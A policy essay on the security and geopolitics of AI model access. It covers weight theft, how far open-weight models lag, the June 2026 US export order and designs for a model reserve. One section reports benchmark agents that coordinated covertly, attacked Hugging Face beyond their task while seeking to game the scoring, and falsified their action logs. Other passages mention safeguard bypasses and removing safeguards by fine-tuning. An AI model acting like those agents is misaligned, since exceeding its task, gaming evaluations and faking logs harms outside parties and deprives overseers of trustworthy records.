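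Fuel suppliers never had this problem. A power company could use Urenco's enriched uranium for 50 years without learning anything about centrifuges.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once, without the filters and monitoring that run on the provider's computers.

RAND's five security levels, published in 2024, correspond to increasingly strong types of attacker. The budgets below are rough figures for a single operation.

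| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies | $1 billion |

Laboratories' security has improved since 2024, when none met level three. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic introduced measures meant to stop most criminal groups and corporate spies, but said they were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. That is close to level three but falls short on insiders. There is little public evidence that any laboratory could now keep out a determined state. A model worth billions of dollars, with military uses, is the kind of target for which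 a state would mount a top-priority operation.

Central custody helps protect weights from theft, because a provider that keeps them in a few data centres has fewer places to guard than one that licenses operators in 20 countries. It can also restrict outgoing traffic and the number of staff with access. But a single theft has worse consequences than it did with centrifuges. Pakistan needed years of buying and building to use the designs that Khan took, while a state with a good data centre could run stolen weights within days.

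### Getting a similar model from someone else

Most people who want a powerful model without a provider's restrictions can wait a few months and download something comparable instead of stealing one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones on a general index of model performance. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

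These lags show no obvious trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

Such figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Comparisons of public models also leave out the stronger models that laboratories haven't released.

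For a supplier worried about misuse, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking matters more than how far they lag in general ability. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026, and its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

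AISI had reached a similar estimate in July. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3) matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The simulation had no defenders, so it shows what a model can do against an easy target. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

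AISI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it to a closed model from June 2026, five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

| What the test measured | Best open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
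| General ability, January to May 2026 | Several | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Hacking, late 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months | AISI |

Developers of open-weight models can also withhold some dangerous capability. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as fears grew that AI would make hacking easier, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement.

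I would be wrong to call this a pointless gesture, but the result is discouraging.

Most of the hacking ability seems to come with general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. This suggests that a competitor's model could gain a good deal of hacking ability by distilling only harmless answers. And since the weights of Moonshot's model are public, anyone with attack material and enough chips can train it on what Moonshot left out.

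Z.ai only delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, for two weeks, while selected security partners evaluated the model. It then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which Z.ai staff later helped to write, points out that the largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. That is less reassuring for GLM-5.3, because its 320 billion parameters take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight AI chips.

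Withholding one model's weights therefore achieves little if another supplier publishes the weights of a model nearly as good. Nuclear exporters had the same problem and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to deal with it. They also had an advantage, because a buyer needed many deliveries of specialised equipment, whereas a single published file can supply everyone.

### What a few months are worth

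If a closed model learns to do something dangerous today, defenders have perhaps half a year to prepare before attackers can do it with a downloaded model. Project Glasswing is the best example of what they can achieve in that time. But even after defenders find 10,000 vulnerabilities, somebody still has to write each fix, send it out and get users to install it.

Software companies commonly get 90 days to fix a flaw before the person who found it publishes the details. If users take another 30 days to install the fix, the whole process takes 120 days. With a lag of six and a half months, or about 195 days, defenders would close in time only the flaws they found in the first 75 days. That is 38% of the flaws found during the lag, if they find them at a steady rate. With a lag of 93 days, they would close none in time. Companies often fix serious flaws much faster than this, but some hospitals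 and factories run equipment that nobody ever updates.

Developers of open-source software often publish the fix for a security flaw before the updated program reaches users, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 this task with the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases for roughly $1,000 each. Once a user visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Software companies can respond by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it, which would help regardless of who holds the weights of the best models.

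People disagree about how bad it is when the lag ends. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of damage. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. Lambert also makes the reasonable point that an exploit is one step in an attack, since someone using the Firefox flaws would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

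A month or two with few reported attacks is weak evidence either way, because victims can take a long time to notice a break-in and may not report it. Governments seem to have planned for the worse case. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets this warning as an admission that nobody can restrict such capabilities to well-meaning users any longer.

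Denying a country enrichment technology delays it far longer than withholding weights delays someone seeking a similar model. Argentina took about five years from starting its secret plant to announcing it, and Iran took about 20 from its first search for centrifuges to enriching uranium at Natanz. These periods are about nine and 37 times as long as a six-and-a-half-month lag for open-weight models. The countries also had to do the work themselves, at great expense and some risk of discovery, while someone who wants an open-weight model only has to wait.

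How much a short delay helps depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, defenders can stay ahead if they keep getting the best models first and use them quickly, so a permanent six-month lead has lasting value. Against an engineered virus, countries would probably need years to build up vaccines and protective equipment, and a model that could help someone make such a virus would remain dangerous however good the newest closed models were. There are signs that open-weight developers aren't treating this risk with much care. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was set.

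### When the danger comes from inside

Keeping the weights in one place also doesn't restrain whoever holds them. A developer can run its own model without filters, and its government may be able to order it to. The planners of 1946 worried that a country would seize the international nuclear plants on its soil. A country with a leading AI developer could gain similar control over a model through a court order or a contract.

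The model itself can also cause harm, even if its weights never leave the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym when some of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

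OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Mistakes in the benchmark made some of their tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found traces of one another in a shared software store and started leaving messages there. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

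The agents were in effect insiders, the kind of threat RAND's third level is supposed to cover. No customer had misused the service, and nobody had stolen anything from OpenAI.

Some agents also found out how to falsify the records of their own actions, so that a transcript showed a different command from the one that had run. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained such entries, all of them minor. This could make it harder to inspect AI companies as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and sample uranium to check an operator's records, but an inspector investigating an agent's actions would depend heavily on logs.

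OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, and a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure was out of scope. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

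Better isolation would presumably have made this attack harder, but researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Publishing the weights wouldn't solve the problem either, since other people would then run the same agents, often with less supervision. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes a loss of control more likely than closed release. For this danger, how a developer trains and supervises its agents probably matters more than where it keeps the weights.

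## Can states get the benefits of AI through access that others control?

A state can benefit greatly from an AI model it doesn't hold, as long as the provider and the provider's government both want its access to continue. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and users everywhere lost access within hours. Access returned in under three weeks, and customers could use slightly weaker models in the meantime, so the harm was probably small. But the customers had done nothing to cause the cut-off and had no say in when it ended.

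### Sharing access, resources or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three kinds of proposals for sharing the benefits of AI. A leading AI country or company could share the resources for building models, such as chips, data and training for engineers. It could share access to finished models, through an app, an API or downloadable weights. Or it could share the proceeds, for example by paying part of AI companies' profits into a global fund.

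The GovAI report also groups the motives for sharing. Some people want faster growth and better public services in poorer countries. Others want "technological self-determination", a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its own values and interests, without undue outside control. The leading AI states also have their own interests, such as winning allies and customers or getting other countries to accept safety standards.

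Cheap access through an API could help growth a good deal but does very little for self-determination. It can even make a country more vulnerable, because the supplier could withdraw a service the country has come to rely on. Dennis and colleagues point out that a supplier may welcome this dependence because it brings leverage. They also mention a proposal for an AI version of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace, in which member countries would commit to safe development and keep high-risk models from non-members. Countries that resented the nuclear bargain would probably resent this one too.

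Governments have spent little on sharing access to AI so far. The US export credit bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help poorer countries buy American AI. Ordinary commerce has done much more to spread access, and by January 2025 people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, though OpenAI excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. The GovAI report therefore takes seriously the objection that special programmes may be redundant.

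### What access has delivered

Access without weights has had a measured benefit in computer security. The defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, while Anthropic kept the weights. The benefit to poorer countries from this kind of access is much less clear.

Dennis and colleagues reported in 2025 that the most advanced systems raised productivity in software-intensive work but helped less with manual work. They also cite analyses suggesting that AI could benefit rich countries more, or sooner. Holding the weights would probably do little to change this, because a country where most people do manual work would have fewer uses for the model either way.

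Price is another obstacle for many users. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year. The World Bank classes a country as low-income if its average annual income is $1,145 or less, so the subscription would have taken at least 21% of the average income in such a country. Providers could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, but Dennis and colleagues note that users elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price.

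Paying for each use is often cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of its most capable general-release model as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a school uses it as a tutor. If a pupil's question and its context take 1,000 tokens and the answer takes 500, each exchange costs 2.8 cents. Twenty questions a day for 40 school days would cost about $22 per pupil. A smaller model would probably be good enough for school maths and would cost much less.

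Remote access to a model also requires an internet connection, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. One study found that 47% of city residents there had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Downloaded weights would solve this problem only for schools with suitable hardware and reliable electricity, which the least connected places are also likely to lack.

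Whether access is enough also depends on what people are owed. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They base this on human rights, the duty to help others, the luck of where a person is born, humanity's shared stock of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. They distinguish this claim from a right to a say in how the technology is governed, which they think people probably also have.

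On this view, a good foreign AI service could give people the material benefit they are owed and still leave their government without influence over the service. The paper acknowledges that the human-rights argument loses force once people's basic needs are met. The argument therefore supports access to a medical service better than access to the best programming model.

One of the paper's examples resembles supplying AI through an API. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century. Only women whose families could hire a Chamberlen benefited. An AI provider can serve millions of people at once, so keeping the weights secret harms the public much less than keeping the forceps secret did. But the provider still chooses whom to serve, as the Chamberlens did.

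### What access leaves out

Providers have good security reasons to know what their customers are doing, and this limits confidentiality. Anthropic requires that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company admits that the policy hurts it with customers. Under such a policy, a company in another jurisdiction may store a month of questions from a foreign ministry's officials.

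Customers don't control the price either. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1 did, but Anthropic could have raised the price instead. Competition offers some protection. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only by use, but then decided to keep it in its more expensive plans from 20 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the decision to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, perhaps to a lesser extent, the Chinese model Kimi 3. Buyers of enriched uranium similarly rely on competition between sellers.

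The provider can also change the model without customers knowing. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on 10 June, the day after the model's release, that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". A government that has built a service on a hosted model has to keep testing whether the model still works as it did before. A power company doesn't have this problem, because fuel in a reactor doesn't change when the supplier changes its policy.

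Customisation services allow some local adaptation, but the leading models still work best in English. Dennis and colleagues argue that local developers might care more about regional diseases, farming practices or areas with intermittent internet. A large provider has less reason to build for these uses if few of the customers can pay.

Access also does little to build a country's skills. People can gain useful skills by building applications on a hosted model, but they don't learn how to train one. People who do learn this often leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there. Sending chips wouldn't solve this alone, since they are of limited use without people who know how to use them.

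Finally, a country that only buys access gets little of the industry or its profits. It could also lose income, because AI may automate the labour-intensive work in which many poorer countries now compete. Sharing the proceeds would compensate for this, and recipients could spend the money on whatever they needed most. But cash wouldn't give them more control over the models. Some access agreements could make matters worse, for example by forbidding the customer to develop a competing model or requiring it to use one provider's cloud service.

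### Open weights as independence

Downloaded weights solve several of these problems. They give a government privacy, the freedom to alter the model, and protection from price rises, although it still has to pay for hardware and electricity.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that downloading open-weight models is the most realistic way for most countries to gain some independence. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that rent out computing power, and only 30 of those countries have regions with the chips that AI needs. The United States and China have 49 such regions, and all other countries have 52. A country without this hardware can't train a leading model, but it can download a small open-weight model and run it on ordinary servers.

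The paper also argues that falling prices won't solve the problem. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But a country that uses a cheap API still sends its data through a foreign company and can't train a model of its own. It now depends on the provider's platform instead of on hardware.

Critics reply that anyone can download the weights, not just those who want independence. The paper concedes this and calls the equalising potential and the security risks inseparable. A few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. The paper adds that hosted models have the same weakness, since researchers used a fine-tuning service to strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. This is a fair warning about fine-tuning services but a weak defence of open weights,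 because a provider can screen the examples or withdraw the altered model, and neither is possible once the weights are on someone else's computer.

Another criticism is that open weights provide less independence than they seem to offer. In the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, the university's rector argues that an open licence doesn't give people real access to a model if they lack the data, computing power and expertise to use it. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open software, data and content that serve development goals, had not certified any AI system when the report came out.

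A small model that runs on ordinary servers may be enough to summarise documents in a local language, but it won't match the best hosted models. GLM-5.3, a larger model, comes much closer and needs only one server, which most governments could afford. Serving a whole population would take many such servers.

A country that relies on open weights also depends on someone to keep publishing them. The best ones now come from China, so the country may be replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one. But it is less dependent on that supplier than it would be on an API provider. If Moonshot or Z.ai stopped publishing, the models that governments had already downloaded would keep working and only gradually fall behind.

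### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The White House had issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test.

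Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

On Friday, 12 June, officials called Anthropic. A source close to the company told Fox Business that in the first call officials gave no details and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It barred every foreign national from both models, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export.

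The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The company said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described it as an escalation in the use of export controls. The firm told AI developers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

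The letter cited national security but didn't explain the concern. A Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post in 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, said the administration was worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. But the order applied equally to a British hospital and a Japanese bank. It may have been this broad because officials were in a hurry, or because a user in a hostile country can easily pretend to be somewhere else.

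### What each side argued

A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", saying the company had dismissed the government's first concerns and could have avoided export controls by taking them more seriously. Officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking ability of the more advanced model. The two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been at a wellness retreat during the calls. A source close to the company denied that he had and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

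Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and the results were minor. It reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company said that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

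If Anthropic's tests are right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, judging by the evidence in the Amazon report. They could have got the same exploit from Kimi K2.7, which an American order can't withdraw. The government still had a reasonable argument for caution, because the model had been out for only three days and a narrow bypass might have led to a wider one. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a broad way around such safeguards. Barring allied governments and ordinary businesses without warning, over a problem in the provider's own filters, is harder to defend.

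European officials mostly objected to being treated as a threat. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wrote on social media that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). She called powerful AI models a shared global challenge and asked for cooperation. The European Commission said it was assessing the practical consequences. Euronews summed up the European reaction in the headline *'Wake-up call'* (2026).

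### Who kept access, and who had to wait

The shutdown didn't cut off everyone. About 200 organisations, including the US government, had received an earlier version, Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some of them kept it. Two American firms, the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, confirmed they still had access.

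On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would start with a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the government. The government was now influencing who could use the newest models of two leading developers.

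Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. A set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, but Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

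| Users | 12 June | After 26 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragos and Cisco, with Mythos Preview | Kept it | Kept it | Kept it |
| Selected US organisations, with Mythos 5 | Lost it | More than 100 had access | Had access |
| Foreign partners due to use Mythos 5 | Barred | Barred | Waiting on talks with the US government |
| General public, with Fable 5 | Lost it | Still without it | Regained it on 1 July |
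| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Had only an offer | Had only an offer | Began testing Mythos 5 by September |

ENISA did not have access to the model before the order, although Constantin reported that the order had cut the agency off. Anthropic had invited the European Commission to arrange access after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency wasn't yet using the model. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source who said the two sides were still negotiating the terms of secure access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reported that the Commission had confirmed a meeting planned for 18 June was still due to take place.

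ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that the agency didn't get the newer version, 5.1. The order can explain only part of the delay, because the order lasted 18 days and the EU also had to set up its own security arrangements. Still, ENISA, which helps protect 27 countries from hackers, got the model months after American companies did. If defenders have only about half a year before a similar open-weight model appears, a three-month wait uses up about half of that time.

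Fable 5 also came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. When it blocked a request, the older Opus 4.8 model answered instead. Foreign customers had no part in deciding whether the added protection justified these drawbacks.

Anthropic promised Washington that it would give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. According to DW, Lutnick's letter tied the lifting of the controls to commitments of this kind. Lutnick also wrote on X that the two weeks of work had been about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

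These arrangements might make another sudden order less likely, because officials will see problems before a release. But they also give one government a regular role in deciding what everyone else can use. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order barred British nationals three days later. Bove describes the relationship between the company and the administration as a fragile truce, with a continuing risk that the government will switch the models off again.

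### What states did next

Governments often call their response to this kind of risk "sovereign AI", meaning an effort to have models or computing capacity that foreigners can't switch off. The June order gave them a strong argument for it, but most of the large programmes were already under way.

The best-known European plan is for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025, and that April the Commission planned up to five. After EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* that Europe planned seven for about €30 billion. Von der Leyen said that Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion.

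The plan has therefore grown since 2025, but the order may not be the reason. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by mid-2025, so demand already exceeded its plans. The EU also has measures that would give European suppliers an edge when public bodies buy cloud and AI services for their most sensitive work. The Commission presented them at the start of June, The Star reported, slightly too early for them to be a response to the order.

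Programmes elsewhere are older still. India approved its IndiaAI programme in 2024, and developing local applications with open-source models is a core part of it. South Korea chose five teams to build national models in August 2025, and Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus the next month. The case for spending more probably became stronger in June 2026, because before then a finance minister could dismiss as far-fetched the idea that the United States would cut off a friendly country's AI.

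Computing centres would give Europe only part of the independence it wants. The gigafactories, at about €4.3 billion each, would let European developers train larger models, and governments could run open-weight models there if they lost access to American ones. But the centres would still need advanced chips, most of which come from American designers, and the United States already restricts their export. Installed chips normally keep working after the supplier stops selling them, so the centres would offer some protection against a cutoff, though less as the hardware ages.

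Small countries face a decision about AI much like the one about uranium enrichment. Developing a leading model is so expensive that a country with few users would struggle to recover the cost. Adapting an existing open-weight model costs far less and would keep essential services running if a supplier cut off access. Building a national model from scratch makes more sense for a large market, or for a government that values the skills and prestige enough to pay for them.

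### Hours of notice and months of fuel

A reactor can keep running on the fuel already inside it when a supplier stops deliveries. If the operator reloads once a year and the cut-off comes at a random time, the reactor has on average six months before its next reload is due. It can then run longer at reduced power, as Tarapur did, and some operators keep spare fuel. A government can use those months to negotiate, find another seller or go to court.

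Users of Fable 5 had no such time. Anthropic received the letter on a Friday evening and switched the model off the same day. The company itself seems to have had at most 90 minutes' warning.

But an AI customer can recover from a cutoff much faster than a power company can. A company that lost Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within minutes if its software supported them, or within days or weeks if it had to rewrite and retest the software. For most users in June 2026, losing Fable 5 meant using the next best model. A power company can take years to change suppliers because nuclear fuel assemblies have to fit its particular reactor.

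The loss would be worse for a service that works with only one model. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a day and its staff can process 2,000 without the model. After an 18-day cut-off, it would have 144,000 unprocessed claims. If it could then process 12,000 a day while new claims kept arriving at the same rate, it would need another 72 days to clear the backlog, four times as long as the cut-off. Governments are likely to become more exposed to such losses as they hand more work to AI agents.

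AI providers are also less independent of each other than enrichment companies are. The four big enrichment companies are spread across Russia, China and Western Europe, so no single government can stop them all. Most of the strongest AI models come from the United States, and the main alternatives are Chinese. A customer that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI is still dependent on the US government, which asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 while the order against Anthropic was still in force.

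The cut-offs also had different causes. In both nuclear disputes, the customer's behaviour was part of the reason. The United States stopped supplying Tarapur because India had tested a bomb and refused full safeguards, and Iran had broken its own agreement before France withheld uranium from Eurodif. The June order came from a weakness in an American product and a quarrel between an American company and its government, so customers could not have prevented it by being good allies or accepting more inspections.

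## What would an AI counterpart of the fuel bank have to guarantee?

An AI reserve would have to keep a country's hospitals, ministries and companies supplied with a good model after their usual supplier had stopped serving them. The IAEA bank stores uranium hexafluoride, which can sit in a steel cylinder for decades. A model's answers can't be stored in advance, because people haven't asked the questions yet. The reserve could only stockpile a copy of the weights, which the supplier wants to withhold, and the chips to run it.

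A stored model also ages. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in general ability, so a closed model more than three months old was probably no better than something the customer could download. A reserve of closed weights would therefore need a new model every three months or so, and a developer has most reason to guard its newest weights. (The lag is longer on private tests and for hacking, so a closed model would keep its advantage longer there.)

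Speed matters much more for an AI reserve than for a fuel bank. The IAEA can take weeks over a request because a reactor has months of fuel inside it. The US order of June 2026 took effect at once and ended after 18 days, so a reserve with the IAEA's procedure might have released nothing in time. A useful guarantee would have to start within hours, before anyone had proved that the rest of the market had failed. It could be short, perhaps three months, because most customers could switch suppliers by then. The reserve model wouldn't have to match the best one, as long as essential services kept working.

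### Five designs

The table compares five ways to provide such a guarantee. None of them seems to exist yet as an international scheme.

| Design | What triggers it | Who decides | Who could use it | Could the supplier's government block it? | What a thief or defector would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup contracts among providers | A provider cuts off a customer that has kept to its terms | Nobody, if the contract is automatic | Paying customers with checked identities | Yes, if it governs all the providers | Ordinary API access |
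| Encrypted weights in escrow | A cut-off longer than an agreed period | A panel of key holders | States that accept inspection of how they use the model | Yes, before the deposit; afterwards only with enough keys | A whole leading model |
| Reserved chips running an open-weight or older model | The owner's own decision | The owner, or a regional group | The owners | Only by refusing replacement chips | The chips, and weights that are public or out of date |
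| Jointly owned developer | Nothing, since owners have access all the time | The owners, under a treaty | The owners and their customers | Only if it hosts the developer or controls its chips | The weights and the knowledge of how to train them |
| Money to buy service | A price rise, or a move to a dearer supplier | The fund's board | Poorer countries | Yes, because money can't buy a banned service | Cash |

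Backup contracts most closely resemble the six-country plan of 2006, in which other enrichment companies would have taken over a broken contract. If Anthropic stopped serving a hospital in Lisbon, for example, Google would accept the hospital's requests the same day at a price agreed in advance. The hospital would have to test its software with both models beforehand, and Google would have to keep spare chips. Covering the loss is easy when one country loses its supply, but if a provider with 30% of the market went down everywhere, the others would need 43% more capacity to replace it.

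These contracts would protect customers well against a bankruptcy or a quarrel with one company. They would do little against an order from the US government, which restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. To guard against such an order, at least one of the companies would have to be outside the United States, such as France's Mistral or a Chinese developer. Its own government could block it too, but two rival governments are unlikely to cut off the same customer in the same week, and uranium buyers already rely on that.

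In software escrow, a long-standing practice, a vendor deposits its source code with a third party, which gives it to customers if the vendor goes bankrupt. An AI developer could similarly encrypt its weights, store the file in a neutral country and divide the decryption key among several holders.

The standard way to divide a key is secret sharing. Suppose any three of five holders should be able to release the model. The developer picks a random quadratic curve whose value at zero is the key, and gives each holder one point on the curve. Any three holders can work out the key because three points determine a quadratic, but two holders learn nothing about it because their points are consistent with every possible key. If the holders are the developer, its government, the host country, the customers and an international agency, the developer and its government can't block a release by themselves.

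The mathematics helps only if the government allows the deposit. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" would have regulated the storage of advanced model weights in every country, with almost no restrictions for a small group of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. But a future administration could introduce a similar rule, and the countries with the most reason to want an escrow would probably not be among those allies.

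A release is also hard to reverse, even on sealed hardware, and a government might provoke a cut-off to get the weights. The rules would have to exclude cut-offs that the customer caused, and deciding who was at fault would take time. Escrow makes most sense for an agency that has spent a year adapting one model and needs that model back. For general use, any weights the developer would risk depositing would be too old to be of much use.

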